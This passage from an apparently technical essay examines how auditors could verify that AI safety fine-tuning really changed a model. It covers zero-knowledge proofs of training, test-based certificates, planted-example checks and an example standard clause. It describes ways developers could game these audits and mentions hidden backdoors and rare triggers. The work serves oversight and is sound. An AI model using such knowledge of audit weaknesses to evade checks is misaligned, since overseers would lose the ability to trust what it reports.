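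Good results are also ambiguous, since a model might refuse harmful requests because of its latest safety fine-tuning, an earlier round of training or its pretraining data. None of these government evaluations compares a finished model with the checkpoint from just before its safety fine-tuning, so none can measure what that fine-tuning added. If a company has released both versions, an outsider could make that comparison without knowing anything else about how the model was trained.

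## Proving the result instead of the procedure

When a company keeps the versions of its model from before and after safety training secret, outsiders can't compare them. The company can still prove facts about them, and cryptographers have designed several proofs about the finished model instead of the steps that produced it. A model that safety training left unchanged would fail some of these proofs and pass others.

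### Distance from the best possible model

Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, start from the problem that a developer can try many seeds in private and prove only one run. To measure what a developer could gain from this, they trained a logistic regression model on each of five datasets, then 1,000 more per dataset that differed only in the seed. For 1.5% to 13.5% of the confident predictions, depending on the dataset, at least one of the 1,000 models gave the opposite result. A developer couldn't reverse all of these predictions with one seed, but it could pick a seed that changed the outcome for a particular person.

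An auditor could choose the seed instead, but Tan and colleagues point out that the developer would then have to retrain the model for each auditor. Computing the seed from the dataset commitment doesn't work either, because a commitment includes random numbers, and the developer can redo it with new ones until it produces a seed they like. A public source of randomness avoids both problems but makes everyone depend on an outside service.

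Their own proof has no seed, learning rate or number of steps. The developer proves that its weights $w$ are close to $w^*$, the weights with the lowest possible loss on the committed data:

$$\|w - w^*\| \le \varepsilon$$

Nobody has to know $w^*$. Suppose the loss is strongly convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl whose curvature is at least $m$ in every direction. Then the distance to the bottom is at most the slope divided by the curvature:

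$$\|w - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(w)\|}{m}$$

Adding the common penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to a convex loss makes its curvature at least $\lambda$, so the developer computes one gradient over the whole dataset and proves that its length is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$.

Stopping early fails this test because the slope is still steep. One example is a model with a single weight $w$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$, which has a curvature of 1. At a starting weight of 0, the slope has size 3, so the developer can prove only that the weight is within 3 of the optimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance. The distance is 1.05 after 10 steps and first drops below 0.01 at step 55. With a learning rate of $10^{-9}$, the distance is still 2.999997 after 1,000 steps. An ordinary proof of training would accept all of these runs, but a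 test with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would accept only the run that reached step 55.

The test also limits the choice of seed. A strongly convex loss has only one lowest point, so the seed can matter only if the runs end some distance away from it. Tan and colleagues compared the 1,000 seeds with 1,000 models sampled from within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The table shows the share of confident predictions that at least one model reversed:

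| Dataset | Different seeds | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Bank | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Chess1 | 13.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Chess2 | 13.4% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Heart | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0% |

These models were sampled at random, whereas a developer looking for a particular reversal would choose one deliberately. But there is a mathematical limit on how far any such model can move a prediction, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that limit was below 5 percentage points for most cases. Predictions already close to 50% remain easy to reverse.

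Proving this took 13 minutes for a dataset of about 30,000 examples and 4.9 hours for one of 246,000. Tan and colleagues estimate that Garg and colleagues' scheme would need 145 hours to prove 1,000 passes through a dataset about as large as the second. Rounding can't help the developer, because the arithmetic always rounds towards a larger distance.

The developer still has some freedom, because the optimum depends on the data and the penalty. If the data is useless, the best model for it will be useless too. A heavy penalty for moving away from the starting weights would keep the optimum close to them, as in preference fine-tuning.

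The bigger problem is that the loss of a deep network isn't convex, so a slope of zero doesn't mean that the model is near the best one. Take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. Its gradient is

$$\big((ab-1)\,b,\;\; (ab-1)\,a\big)$$

At $a = b = 0$ the gradient is zero, but the loss is ½ and its minimum is 0. This is a miniature version of the LoRA adapter whose two matrices both start at zero. A test that measured only the gradient would give that adapter a perfect score, even though it can never learn anything.

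Tan and colleagues tested only logistic regression and support vector machines, which are both simple classifiers. They cite work that recasts some neural networks as convex problems, but acknowledge that their technique can't be applied to the networks Kaizen handles.

### A score on texts the auditor picks

zkLLMPoT, the system that Liang and colleagues designed for language models, leaves training out of the proof altogether. It works like this:

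1. The auditor fixes a scoring rule, such as the average loss, and the range of scores that it will accept.
2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the texts and proves the score.

As in Luck and colleagues' template, the developer can't fit the model to texts it hasn't seen, but it knows the scoring rule in advance and can train the model to score well under it.

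The proof in step 4 works backwards from the score. A random check turns a claim about the last layer's output into two smaller claims, one about that layer's weights and one about its input. The input is the previous layer's output, so the process repeats until it reaches the auditor's own texts, which the auditor can check directly. The auditor checks the claims about weights against the commitment. Liang and colleagues put the chance of proving a false score at about $2^{-127}$.

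The system can also compare two committed models. If $\theta_0$ is the starting checkpoint, $\theta_T$ is the finished model and $S$ is the set of test texts, the auditor could require

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_0; S) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_T; S) \ge \delta$$

for some margin $\delta$ above zero. A run with a learning rate of zero would fail, since the two losses would be equal. This is the before-and-after comparison that the government evaluations lack. The auditor would need to know that $\theta_0$ really is the starting checkpoint, because a developer could commit to a deliberately bad model and claim a large improvement over it. A public checkpoint with a known hash would prevent that.

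Someone also has to choose the margin. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. They note that each new task needs its own calibration. Nobody seems to have done that calibration for refusals.

On one A100 processor, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. For the smaller models, committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer does this only once. None of these times depends on how long the developer trained the model.

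These figures need some caution because Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers with the right dimensions, and added up the results. They write that their prototype combines all these pieces into one proof, but they don't report a complete run on a real trained model. The totals cover only the operations they measured, and part of the 13-billion figure is interpolated.

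The times are also for a single text of 512 tokens. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of texts, a test with 10,000 texts would take 15 days for the largest model on one processor. Shorter texts would take less time. For a model of the same size, Liao and colleagues needed about 249 seconds to prove one training step on one example, so a test with 1,000 texts would take about as long to prove as 500 such steps. The setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a thorough test could take longer to prove than a short training run.

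### Low loss on refusals

Liang and colleagues propose the loss on a set of refusals as one of their safety checks. A model with surface refusals can have a low loss. In the hypothetical 40-token refusal described earlier, training that improved only the first five tokens cut the total loss from 10.1 to about 1.8, or from 0.25 to about 0.05 per token. An auditor who required an average below 0.1 would accept that model.

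The test never measures what the model would write after it had begun to comply. An auditor could fix this by using texts like Qi and colleagues' recovery examples and scoring only the refusal in each. zkLLMPoT supports masks that exclude part of a text from the loss, so this should need no new cryptography, though Liang and colleagues don't test it.

Measuring loss can also give a poor score to a model that refuses firmly in its own words, because the model may assign a low probability to the auditor's wording. The auditor could instead ask for the model's answers, with a proof that the committed model generated them, and read them. Systems such as zkLLM already prove that a committed model produced a given output.

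Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading their certificate as a general guarantee of safety. It establishes one score on one set of texts.

### Training and testing on the same commitments

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system for proving both the training and the result. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. An auditor can then send any function of the data and the weights, and the developer proves what the function returns.

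For safety fine-tuning, one function could count the refusals that remain after removing duplicates, and another could score the model on fresh requests. Because both would use the commitments from the training proof, the developer couldn't show the auditor one dataset and train on another. These uses are inferences, while the examples Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give include checking for copyrighted training data and for censorship by a social media company.

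ZKAudit also stops the developer from choosing the order of the training examples. The developer publishes a commitment to each example in a fixed sorted order, and a public source of randomness then determines the training order.

The tests used image classifiers and small recommender systems, both far smaller than a language model. An audit cost as little as $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a recommender. Greater numerical precision made the proofs much slower. For one training step on one image, proving took 47.5 seconds with 12 binary digits after the point and 328 seconds with 15.

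This gives developers a reason to use low-precision numbers, which can erase small updates. If rounding erased every update, the training proof would still be valid, but a before-and-after test on the same commitments would show that the model hadn't changed.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit doesn't protect against maliciously chosen training data. An auditor's function can check the data only for problems the auditor has thought of.

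### Limits on how far the weights moved

Another kind of proof compares the weights before and after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) considers the case where someone fine-tunes a trusted model that another company released. The proof is meant to show that the fine-tuner made only the kind of change they declared, and didn't secretly insert a backdoor or remove the model's refusals.

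If $\Delta$ is the difference between the new and old weights, the fine-tuner can prove that the size of $\Delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$, that its rank is at most $r$ (which is true of a LoRA update of rank $r$), or that at most $k$ weights changed.

All three are upper limits, so an unchanged model always passes, because its $\Delta$ is zero and therefore has zero size, zero rank and no changed weights. Upper limits suit Shang and colleagues' purpose, since a model that nobody altered can't have a new backdoor. But an auditor looking for vacuous compliance needs evidence that the model changed enough. A proof with a very small $\varepsilon$ could even be evidence that the safety training did almost nothing.

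It would probably be easy to turn the proof of size around. The fine-tuner multiplies each entry of $\Delta$ by a random +1 or −1 and adds up the results to get a number $z$. The cross terms cancel on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[z^2] = \|\Delta\|^2$$

Shang and colleagues have the fine-tuner prove that many such numbers are small. An auditor could instead ask for proof that their average square is above a minimum that an unchanged model would not reach. This variant is derived from their work and has not been published as a protocol. A developer could also pass it by adding random noise that has no effect on refusals, which is the usual problem with weight distance.

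Shang and colleagues tested their system by fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. The proof took 6.2 minutes to produce on one processor core and 10.5 milliseconds to check. Their prototype simulates one of the commitment schemes, so these times could differ in a secure version.

One of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with its method. The paper reports that the size proof rejected updates 1.5 times the permitted size in 498 of 500 trials. These trials used 40 random numbers and an error setting of 0.5%, for which the paper's formula gives a cut-off of about $4.4\varepsilon$. Each number would then exceed the cut-off about 0.3% of the time, so the proof should reject only about one such update in eight. The prototype may have used a different cut-off, but an auditor should check this before relying on the size proof.

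Shang and colleagues state that their proofs constrain how the weights change, not how the model behaves, and they recommend combining the proofs with tests of behaviour.

### Planted examples

An auditor can also check whether a model learned something that it could only have learned from the training data. *vTune*, by Zhang, Pal and colleagues, presents such a test for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model on their data. The company might save money by returning the original model unchanged, which would be much like training it with a learning rate of zero.

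Before handing over the data, the customer adds extra examples, usually about 0.5% of the total. Each is based on a real example, with a trigger phrase at the end of the request and an unusual signature phrase at the start of the answer. Afterwards, the customer sends the model requests that contain the trigger. The model passes if the signature appears in at least 10% of the answers.

Zhang, Pal and colleagues tried this with seven datasets on Llama 2 and Gemma models. In most cases, the signature appeared in at least 88% of the answers. The lowest rate, 36%, was for summaries of Japanese news articles. They estimate that a model without the training would have less than a 1 in $10^{33}$ chance of passing. The company has to do about 1% more work, far less than any cryptographic proof would require. The customer doesn't need to see the weights, so the test also worked on two OpenAI models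 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

Passing the test shows that the model learned from the planted examples, but not much about whether the company trained it on the rest of the data. All the planted examples in a dataset share the same trigger and signature, and in one experiment five of them were enough for the model to learn the pattern. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 50 planted ones, a random tenth would contain five on average. It seems a company could train on that tenth, skip the rest and have a good chance of passing. Zhang, Pal and colleagues also note that the test doesn't show how many iterations the company ran, or whether it used LoRA or trained all the weights.

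The method is harder to use in a safety audit, where the developer normally supplies the data. The auditor would have to add examples to the developer's dataset without the developer recognising them. A developer who found them could train the model on only those examples, and it would learn the signature without learning to refuse.

The evidence on how easy planted examples are to find is mixed. Zhang, Pal and colleagues gave GPT-4o 11 mixtures, and it found the planted examples in only one, a set of 100 examples of which 10 were planted. But when the researchers searched five of the datasets for frequently repeated ten-word phrases, in two of them they reached a planted example after looking at only 0.5% of the data. A developer wouldn't know in advance which phrase length to search for, but could try several.

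An auditor might learn more by planting examples that concern safety. For instance, it could add refusals of requests to make an invented poison, then test the model on reworded requests for the same poison. The model couldn't have learned about the poison anywhere else, so refusing would be evidence that the training had taught it something that generalised. But the model might refuse to make anything described as a poison even without this training, so the auditor would have to test the starting checkpoint too. Nobody seems to have tried this.

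### Whether a good test makes the training proof unnecessary

If a test can catch a run with a learning rate of zero and a proof of training can't, there may be little reason to prove the training at all. People who use a model care about what it does, and a developer who gets good results with an unusual recipe shouldn't fail an audit because of the recipe. Proving a test result also takes the same amount of computation however long the training took.

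The main reply is that a finite test can easily miss a rare trigger. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that 1 in 100,000 requests would trigger it. If the model passes a test with 10,000 random requests, the auditor's estimate should fall only to about 0.9%.

Knowing the training data could help more. If a trusted reader has approved every example, and the developer proves that it used no others, the fine-tuning is less likely to have introduced a hidden behaviour. *PoTS* (2025) makes a similar case for its method, which checks the training steps to detect backdoors. It argues that audits after training can miss backdoors that change the weights only slightly. But approved data wouldn't rule out a hidden behaviour already in the starting checkpoint.

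Privacy is the clearest case where a proof of the procedure adds something. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues explain in *Confidential-DPproof* that attacks on a finished model can establish only a lower bound on how much it leaks, because a better attack might reveal more. A proof that the developer trained with differential privacy can give an upper bound, provided the data meet the theorem's assumptions.

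Jailbreak tests have the same limitation, because a model that resists 30 known jailbreaks may still fail against a new one. But without a comparable theorem for safety fine-tuning, a proof that the developer used a good recipe can only make a hidden failure less likely. How much less likely depends on the experimental evidence for that recipe.

Some rules also concern the training itself. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that many rules for advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and that regulators have to rely on companies' own figures. A refusal test can't show how much computation a company used.

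Peigné and colleagues also dispute the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for the largest models. If they are right, impracticality is a weaker objection to proving the training. But even with a more efficient proof, a run with a learning rate of zero would pass, so the auditor would still have to test the model.

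## Which recipe parameters a standard would fix, bound or test

A standard that accepts proofs of training has to rule out recipes that do nothing. Depending on the parameter, it can require an exact value, set a minimum, maximum or range, have the auditor draw a value at random, or require a test of the finished model. Developers have no honest reason to leave the starting checkpoint open, so the standard can fix its hash. Good learning rates differ between models, so a range works better. The order of the training data usually shouldn't matter much, so the auditor can draw it at random. No rule can fully describe a well-written refusal, so someone has to read the examples or test the model.

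In the table, VFT is the system from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* and ZKAudit is from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. "Could" means that known techniques seem sufficient, though no published system demonstrates the check.

| Parameter | What can go wrong if the developer chooses freely | Suitable constraint | Can a known proof system enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | It has a hidden behaviour, or rescaled weights that barely respond to training | Exact value: a published hash | Yes: VFT |
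| Data size, coverage and response type | The requests are few or alike, and the answers are stock refusals | Minimum counts, a reader's approval and a result test | Counts could be, with VFT's quotas reversed; quality can't |
| Share of safety data in the mix | Other examples dominate the updates, or the model refuses everything | Range | Could be, with a minimum added to VFT's quotas |
| Loss and mask | The mask excludes the answers, so the model learns nothing from them | Exact formula | Loss, yes; the mask could go in VFT's manifest |
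| Optimiser constants | A large $\epsilon$ or a tiny clipping threshold shrinks the updates | Exact values | Yes: VFT |
| Learning-rate schedule | The rate stays near zero for the whole run | Minimum for the sum, range for the peak | Yes: VFT fixes the schedule, and the auditor can add it up |
| Steps and examples seen | The run ends after three steps | Minimum, set jointly with the learning rate | Yes: VFT |
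| Trainable layers, LoRA rank and initialisation | The adapter is too small, or both its matrices start near zero | Exact layers and scaling, minimum rank, auditor's random draw for the initial values | Layers and rank, yes; the random draw could be |
| Precision and tolerance | Rounding erases the updates, or the tolerance hides missing ones | Maximum total error relative to the learning rates | Yes: VFT fixes both |
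| Penalty for leaving the reference model | The best model under the objective is almost the starting one | Exact formula, maximum strength | Could be: VFT describes preference training only as an extension |
| Data order and seed | The developer searches for an order that trains badly | Auditor's random draw, after the developer commits | Yes: ZKAudit, or VFT with an auditor's seed |
| Number of attempts | The developer proves the weakest of many runs | One seed per registered recipe, with a public count | Only for registered attempts |
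| Checkpoint rule | The developer releases an early or unusually weak checkpoint | Exact rule, such as the last step | Last step, yes; a choice based on validation results, no |
| Identity of the proved and released model | The developer proves one model and releases another | Exact match between hashes | Yes for downloadable weights; a hosted model needs further checks |

Anyone who downloads a model can hash its weights and compare the result with the certificate. Merging a LoRA adapter into the original weights or rounding the weights changes the hash, so the developer would need to prove those conversions too. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, the auditor would have to check a sample of live answers, as OATH does for simpler models.

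### Why separate limits fail

Suppose a standard sets only a minimum learning rate of 0.0001. A developer can train for three steps at that rate and comply. If the standard adds a minimum of 300 steps, the developer can declare a schedule that climbs to 0.0001 over 100,000 steps and stop after 300. The learning rates in that run add up to 0.000045, less than the 0.0003 of the three-step run.

Setting each minimum high enough to be safe by itself would reject good recipes, because training can work with few steps if the learning rate is high, or with a low rate if there are many steps. Zbib and colleagues' Llama model refused every harmful prompt after ten steps, and Li and colleagues got their best balance with a learning rate of only $10^{-6}$.

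A joint limit covers the combination. The simplest one sets a minimum $D$ for the sum of the learning rates:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \ge D$$

If $D$ is 0.03, the three-step run reaches 1% of the minimum and the slow-climbing run reaches 0.15%.

This sum gives a step full of safety examples the same credit as a step with none. A standard could therefore also require

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t s_t \ge D_s$$

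where $s_t$ is the share of the answer tokens at step $t$ that come from safety examples. Otherwise a developer could put all the safety examples where the learning rate is lowest. VFT's default schedule lowers the rate along a cosine curve, and on such a curve the last tenth of the steps accounts for only about 0.16% of the total. If safety examples make up a tenth of the data and all come at the end, they get about a sixtieth of the weight they would have in a random order.

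A standard that sets a minimum learning rate also needs to limit rounding error, because at VFT's default precision even a stored rate of 0.00001 would round to zero.

An auditor can compute both sums from a public schedule and batches with public labels. Checking these sums screens out runs that hardly train the model, but it can't guarantee an effect. Five steps with the same settings changed one of Zbib and colleagues' models considerably and another hardly at all.

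### Committing to the recipe before training

Developers may not want to publish their settings. Peigné and colleagues propose binding a developer to a recipe that the auditor never sees. Before training, the developer publishes

$$h = H\big(H(\text{recipe}) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, R(w_0)\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $R$ is the root of a Merkle tree, $w_0$ is the starting weights, and $\|$ joins values together. The recipe is a machine-readable file with the optimiser, the seeds, the number format and even the order in which the processors add numbers, since a different order can round differently. Changing any entry would change $h$.

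The protocol then works like this:

1. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the committed recipe.
2. During training, the developer publishes hashes of the intermediate results at every step and links them in a chain.
3. When the run ends, the auditor signs the end of the chain, which prevents later changes.
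4. The auditor reveals a seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps the developer has to prove.

The auditor must keep the seed secret until the chain is fixed, because a developer who knew which steps it would have to prove could falsify the others. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of missing every false step is about 0.004%. A safety run may last only a few hundred steps, in which case the auditor could ask for proofs of all of them.

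These checks establish only that the training matched the hidden recipe, so they would apparently still accept a learning rate of zero.

The developer can also attach public limits, such as a maximum number of steps or a maximum amount of computation. Each proof adds the latest step to a running total and checks it against the maximum:

$$F(t) = F(t-1) + f(t) \le F_{\max}$$

To rule out vacuous compliance, a standard needs minimums. A proof can check a maximum at every step, but it can confirm a minimum only once the total reaches it. The same kind of counter could add up the learning rates, and the final proof could show that the sum is at least the minimum $D$ without revealing the schedule. Peigné and colleagues don't describe this use, but their general form lets a developer prove the value of a function of the committed recipe and data.

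A safety standard would also need the auditor to supply the seed for shuffling the data, which in the proposal is part of the developer's private recipe.

Committing in advance doesn't stop a developer from doing private trial runs, but a registry could at least list every commitment, including abandoned ones. A certificate would then show how many registered attempts came before it.

The proposal is for the initial training of large models, and nobody has built the whole system. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. The design doesn't yet cover later reinforcement learning, which some developers use for safety.

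### Proving properties of hidden data

A standard might require at least 200 examples for each kind of harm, but a developer might refuse to show them. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for the proportion of records with some attribute, such as the share of women in a medical dataset.

The developer has to establish both that the dataset has the required proportion and that the model came from that dataset.

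In the cryptographic method, the developer splits every number in the dataset into two random-looking shares and sends them to separate servers. With arithmetic modulo 100, for instance, it could split 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, and 107 reduces to 7. Neither share alone reveals anything about the number. Together, the servers count the records, compare the proportion with the requirement and train the model. The auditor has to trust that the servers don't collude.

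Duddu and colleagues also examine a method that needs less computation and infers the proportion from the model. The auditor trains many models on datasets with and without the required proportion, then trains a classifier to tell them apart by their first-layer weights. Because the classifier can make too many mistakes, Duddu and colleagues combine the two methods. In one version, a developer who fails the classifier's check can ask for the cryptographic one. In another, the auditor uses the cryptographic check on some developers who passed.

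The experiments use small models for tasks such as estimating age from X-rays of hands. For a language model, the auditor would have to repeat the safety fine-tuning many times to build the classifier. Duddu and colleagues also assume that the auditor can see the model's weights, which many AI companies would not allow.

VFT's quotas avoid this because they reveal neither the data nor the private weights. However, they count every use of an example, so one refusal used 200 times counts as 200 refusals. Requiring 200 different entries in the Merkle tree wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the same refusal with two source labels would produce two entries. The developer would have to prove that the texts differ.

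ZKAudit suggests a way to find near-copies too. For a copyright audit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues computed numerical features for each image in a training set and proved that none was too similar to the copyright holder's image. The audit cost about 10 cents per image. An auditor could compare refusals with each other in the same way, although the cost for text would depend on the model that computes the features.

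Sampling takes less computation than checking every example, but an exact count is better when the required minimum share is small. In another ZKAudit test, estimating a proportion to within 5 percentage points required 600 samples, and estimating it to within 1 point required 14,979. If safety examples made up 0.5% of a mixture, which is close to the minimum share in Olmo 3's supervised data, even the larger sample wouldn't be enough to guarantee that the true share was above zero.

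Counts of examples still depend on how the examples are labelled. Peigné and colleagues propose having the proof run a public classifier on sampled examples to limit unwanted content. A standard could use a similar classifier to distinguish kinds of refusal. But a developer who has the classifier can write examples that pass it but teach the model little.

A standard that required examples from an approved list would rely less on automatic labels. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) describes a bank that suspects a company of training on the bank's customer records. The bank commits to its records, the company commits to its training data, and an auditor learns which of the committed training records are also in the bank's set, without seeing their contents. A safety body could take the bank's place and commit to examples its staff had read. The developer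 would then prove that it had used at least 5,000 of them.

The membership check adds about 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record, or 100 megabytes and 23 seconds for 5,000 records. The system proves training only for linear and logistic regression. It also uses separate sets of commitments for the training proof and the membership check, and does not verify that both contain the same data. A developer could therefore use approved examples for the membership check and train on others. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

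### An example clause

The example clause below covers supervised safety fine-tuning with LoRA on a model with 8 billion weights. The numbers are illustrative, and a real standard would have to calibrate them.

1. The developer starts from a checkpoint with a published hash and registers commitments to the data and the recipe. The auditor then issues a seed that determines the data order and the initial values of $A$. The certificate states how many seeds the auditor has issued for this model.
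2. The adapters have a rank of at least 16 and cover all attention and feed-forward matrices. Their scaling constant is 2, $B$ starts at zero and $A$ has the usual random scale.
3. The optimiser is AdamW with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and a clipping threshold of 1. The loss covers every token of the desired answers and no others.
4. The peak learning rate is between 0.0001 and 0.0005. The learning rates add up to at least 0.03, and to at least 0.003 when weighted by the share of safety data.
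5. Rounding errors and tolerances, added up over the run, don't exceed 5% of the sum of the learning rates.
6. The data includes at least 5,000 different safety examples that an independent reader has approved. At least 200 cover each of 15 listed harms, 1,000 recover from a harmful opening, 1,000 refuse reworded requests and 1,000 answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. No answer appears in more than 1% of the safety examples.
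7. Safety examples make up 10% to 30% of the examples the model sees.
8. The developer releases the weights from the last step, and their hash matches the certificate.
9. After the developer has committed to those weights, the auditor reveals 10,000 new harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. A quarter of the harmful requests are plain, a quarter are reworded, a quarter spread the request over several messages, and a quarter supply the opening of a harmful answer. The model gives harmful answers to no more than 5% of any group and refuses no more than 10% of the harmless requests.

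A run could meet the minimum in item 4 with two passes through 20,000 examples. With 64 examples per step, that takes 625 steps. If the learning rate peaks at 0.0001 and follows a cosine curve, its sum over those steps is about 0.031.

Item 5 matters because the rounding errors in each stored weight can add up. With 14 binary digits after the point, they could reach 0.019 over 625 steps, or 64% of the minimum sum. With 18 digits, the maximum falls to about 4%. The extra digits could make proving much slower, since ZKAudit's proving time for its image classifier nearly doubled with each one.

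Proving all 625 steps would take about 5.4 hours at VFT's slowest reported speed. At the speeds Liao and colleagues report for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, the same 40,000 examples would take 56 to 115 days on one processor. The published version of VeriLoRA also couldn't prove this recipe, because it uses plain gradient descent and adapts only the value projections.

The next table shows how the clause applies to several weak runs, assuming the starting model would fail the test in item 9. This matters because a model that already passes the test needs no further training to meet it.

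| Run | Do the training rules stop it? | Does the final test stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 625 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-9}$ | Yes: the peak and the sum are too low | Yes |
| Three steps at 0.0001 | Yes: the sum is 1% of the minimum | Almost certainly |
| 5,000 refusals about weapons | Yes: the other 14 harms are missing | Only if the test includes other harms |
| 5,000 requests with the same stock refusal | Yes: one answer appears too often, and there are no recoveries | Probably: the model is likely to continue harmful openings |
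| Varied examples that the model already answers as labelled | No | Yes, if the test includes the requests it fails on |

The clause works well against runs with tiny updates. An auditor can reject such a run before it starts if the schedule is public, or using the final proof if the schedule is private.

Narrow data is harder to guard against, because the clause only covers the kinds of narrowness its drafters thought of. A dataset that covered all 15 harms but contained only English chat requests would satisfy item 6, and the finished model could pass item 9. The model might still help with the same harms in another language or while using software tools.

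A developer could also get around the ban on stock refusals by having another model write 5,000 versions of the same sentence. The reader should notice this, and the required recovery examples would still teach the model something different. But the ban could exclude useful training, such as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense examples, which all had the same one-sentence refusal.

The last run in the table complies with every training rule. An auditor could check for vacuous compliance by measuring the starting model's loss on the training examples. That would require another proof, and a low loss could also come from long refusals with predictable endings.

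### Objections to fixing a recipe

Critics could reasonably say that no single threshold suits every model. A sum of 0.03 might be too small for one model and too large for another, and a change of optimiser would make the threshold meaningless.

The best reply is to calibrate the threshold on reference runs. Starting from the same checkpoint, the auditor trains with a published recipe at an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the usual dose, using three seeds for each. The minimum is the lowest dose at which all three models pass the safety test. The twelve runs together need about as much computation as 5.6 full runs. Proving training steps on Liao and colleagues' smallest model made them 137 times slower. At that slowdown, calibration would add about 4% to the computation needed for a single proved run.

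Calibration works best when the auditor has the starting checkpoint. If the checkpoint is secret, the developer has to do the calibration, and the auditor then needs proofs of those runs too. The minimum also depends on the test used to set it, so a test of plain requests would produce a minimum that suits only plain requests. Each new starting checkpoint would need its own calibration.

Companies could also object that the clause forces them to disclose trade secrets. Private commitments address much of this concern, because a developer could prove that its learning rate falls within the permitted range without revealing the value. In Peigné and colleagues' proposal, the auditor can infer little beyond the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

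Someone still has to read the safety examples, which may be among the developer's most valuable data. A trusted reader under a confidentiality agreement could do it, but that replaces some of the cryptographic guarantee with trust in a person. Secrecy also makes the standard harder to improve. If nobody outside a company can see which recipes passed, researchers can't find out which of them produced safe models and which merely complied.

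A detailed clause could also hold developers to current practice. The example clause permits only supervised fine-tuning, which would exclude the reinforcement learning that Ma and colleagues used successfully. Proof systems add a further restriction. In Peigné and colleagues' design, the checker rejects any operation that the recipe format can't express. A developer who invented a better method might have to wait until both the standard and the proof system were updated to allow it.

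A standard can reduce this risk by accepting alternatives with the same safety effect, as China's TC260 does. A developer with a new method would skip the recipe limits and face a stricter test. But a test can support a claim of equal safety only for the attacks it includes. If taking the test costs less than proving the training, most developers may choose the test, and the recipe limits would then have little effect.

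Requiring a minimum amount of safety training could also make models worse. A developer whose model needs less than that would still have to apply the full amount, and the model might start refusing harmless requests, as Zbib and colleagues' Llama model did within ten steps of refusal-only training.

The clause is meant to prevent this by limiting the share of safety data, requiring harmless examples that sound dangerous, and testing for needless refusals. A standard could also exempt a model from the minimum dose if the starting checkpoint already passes the final test. But there may be no dose that satisfies both limits. Even the five models that Zbib and colleagues trained on mostly harmless examples all refused too many of the study's harmless prompts to meet the example clause's 10% limit. *FalseReject* suggests that better data might solve this, but a standard can't assume that every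 developer has such data. Someone would have to decide how many needless refusals are acceptable in exchange for fewer harmful answers, because calibration can't settle that.
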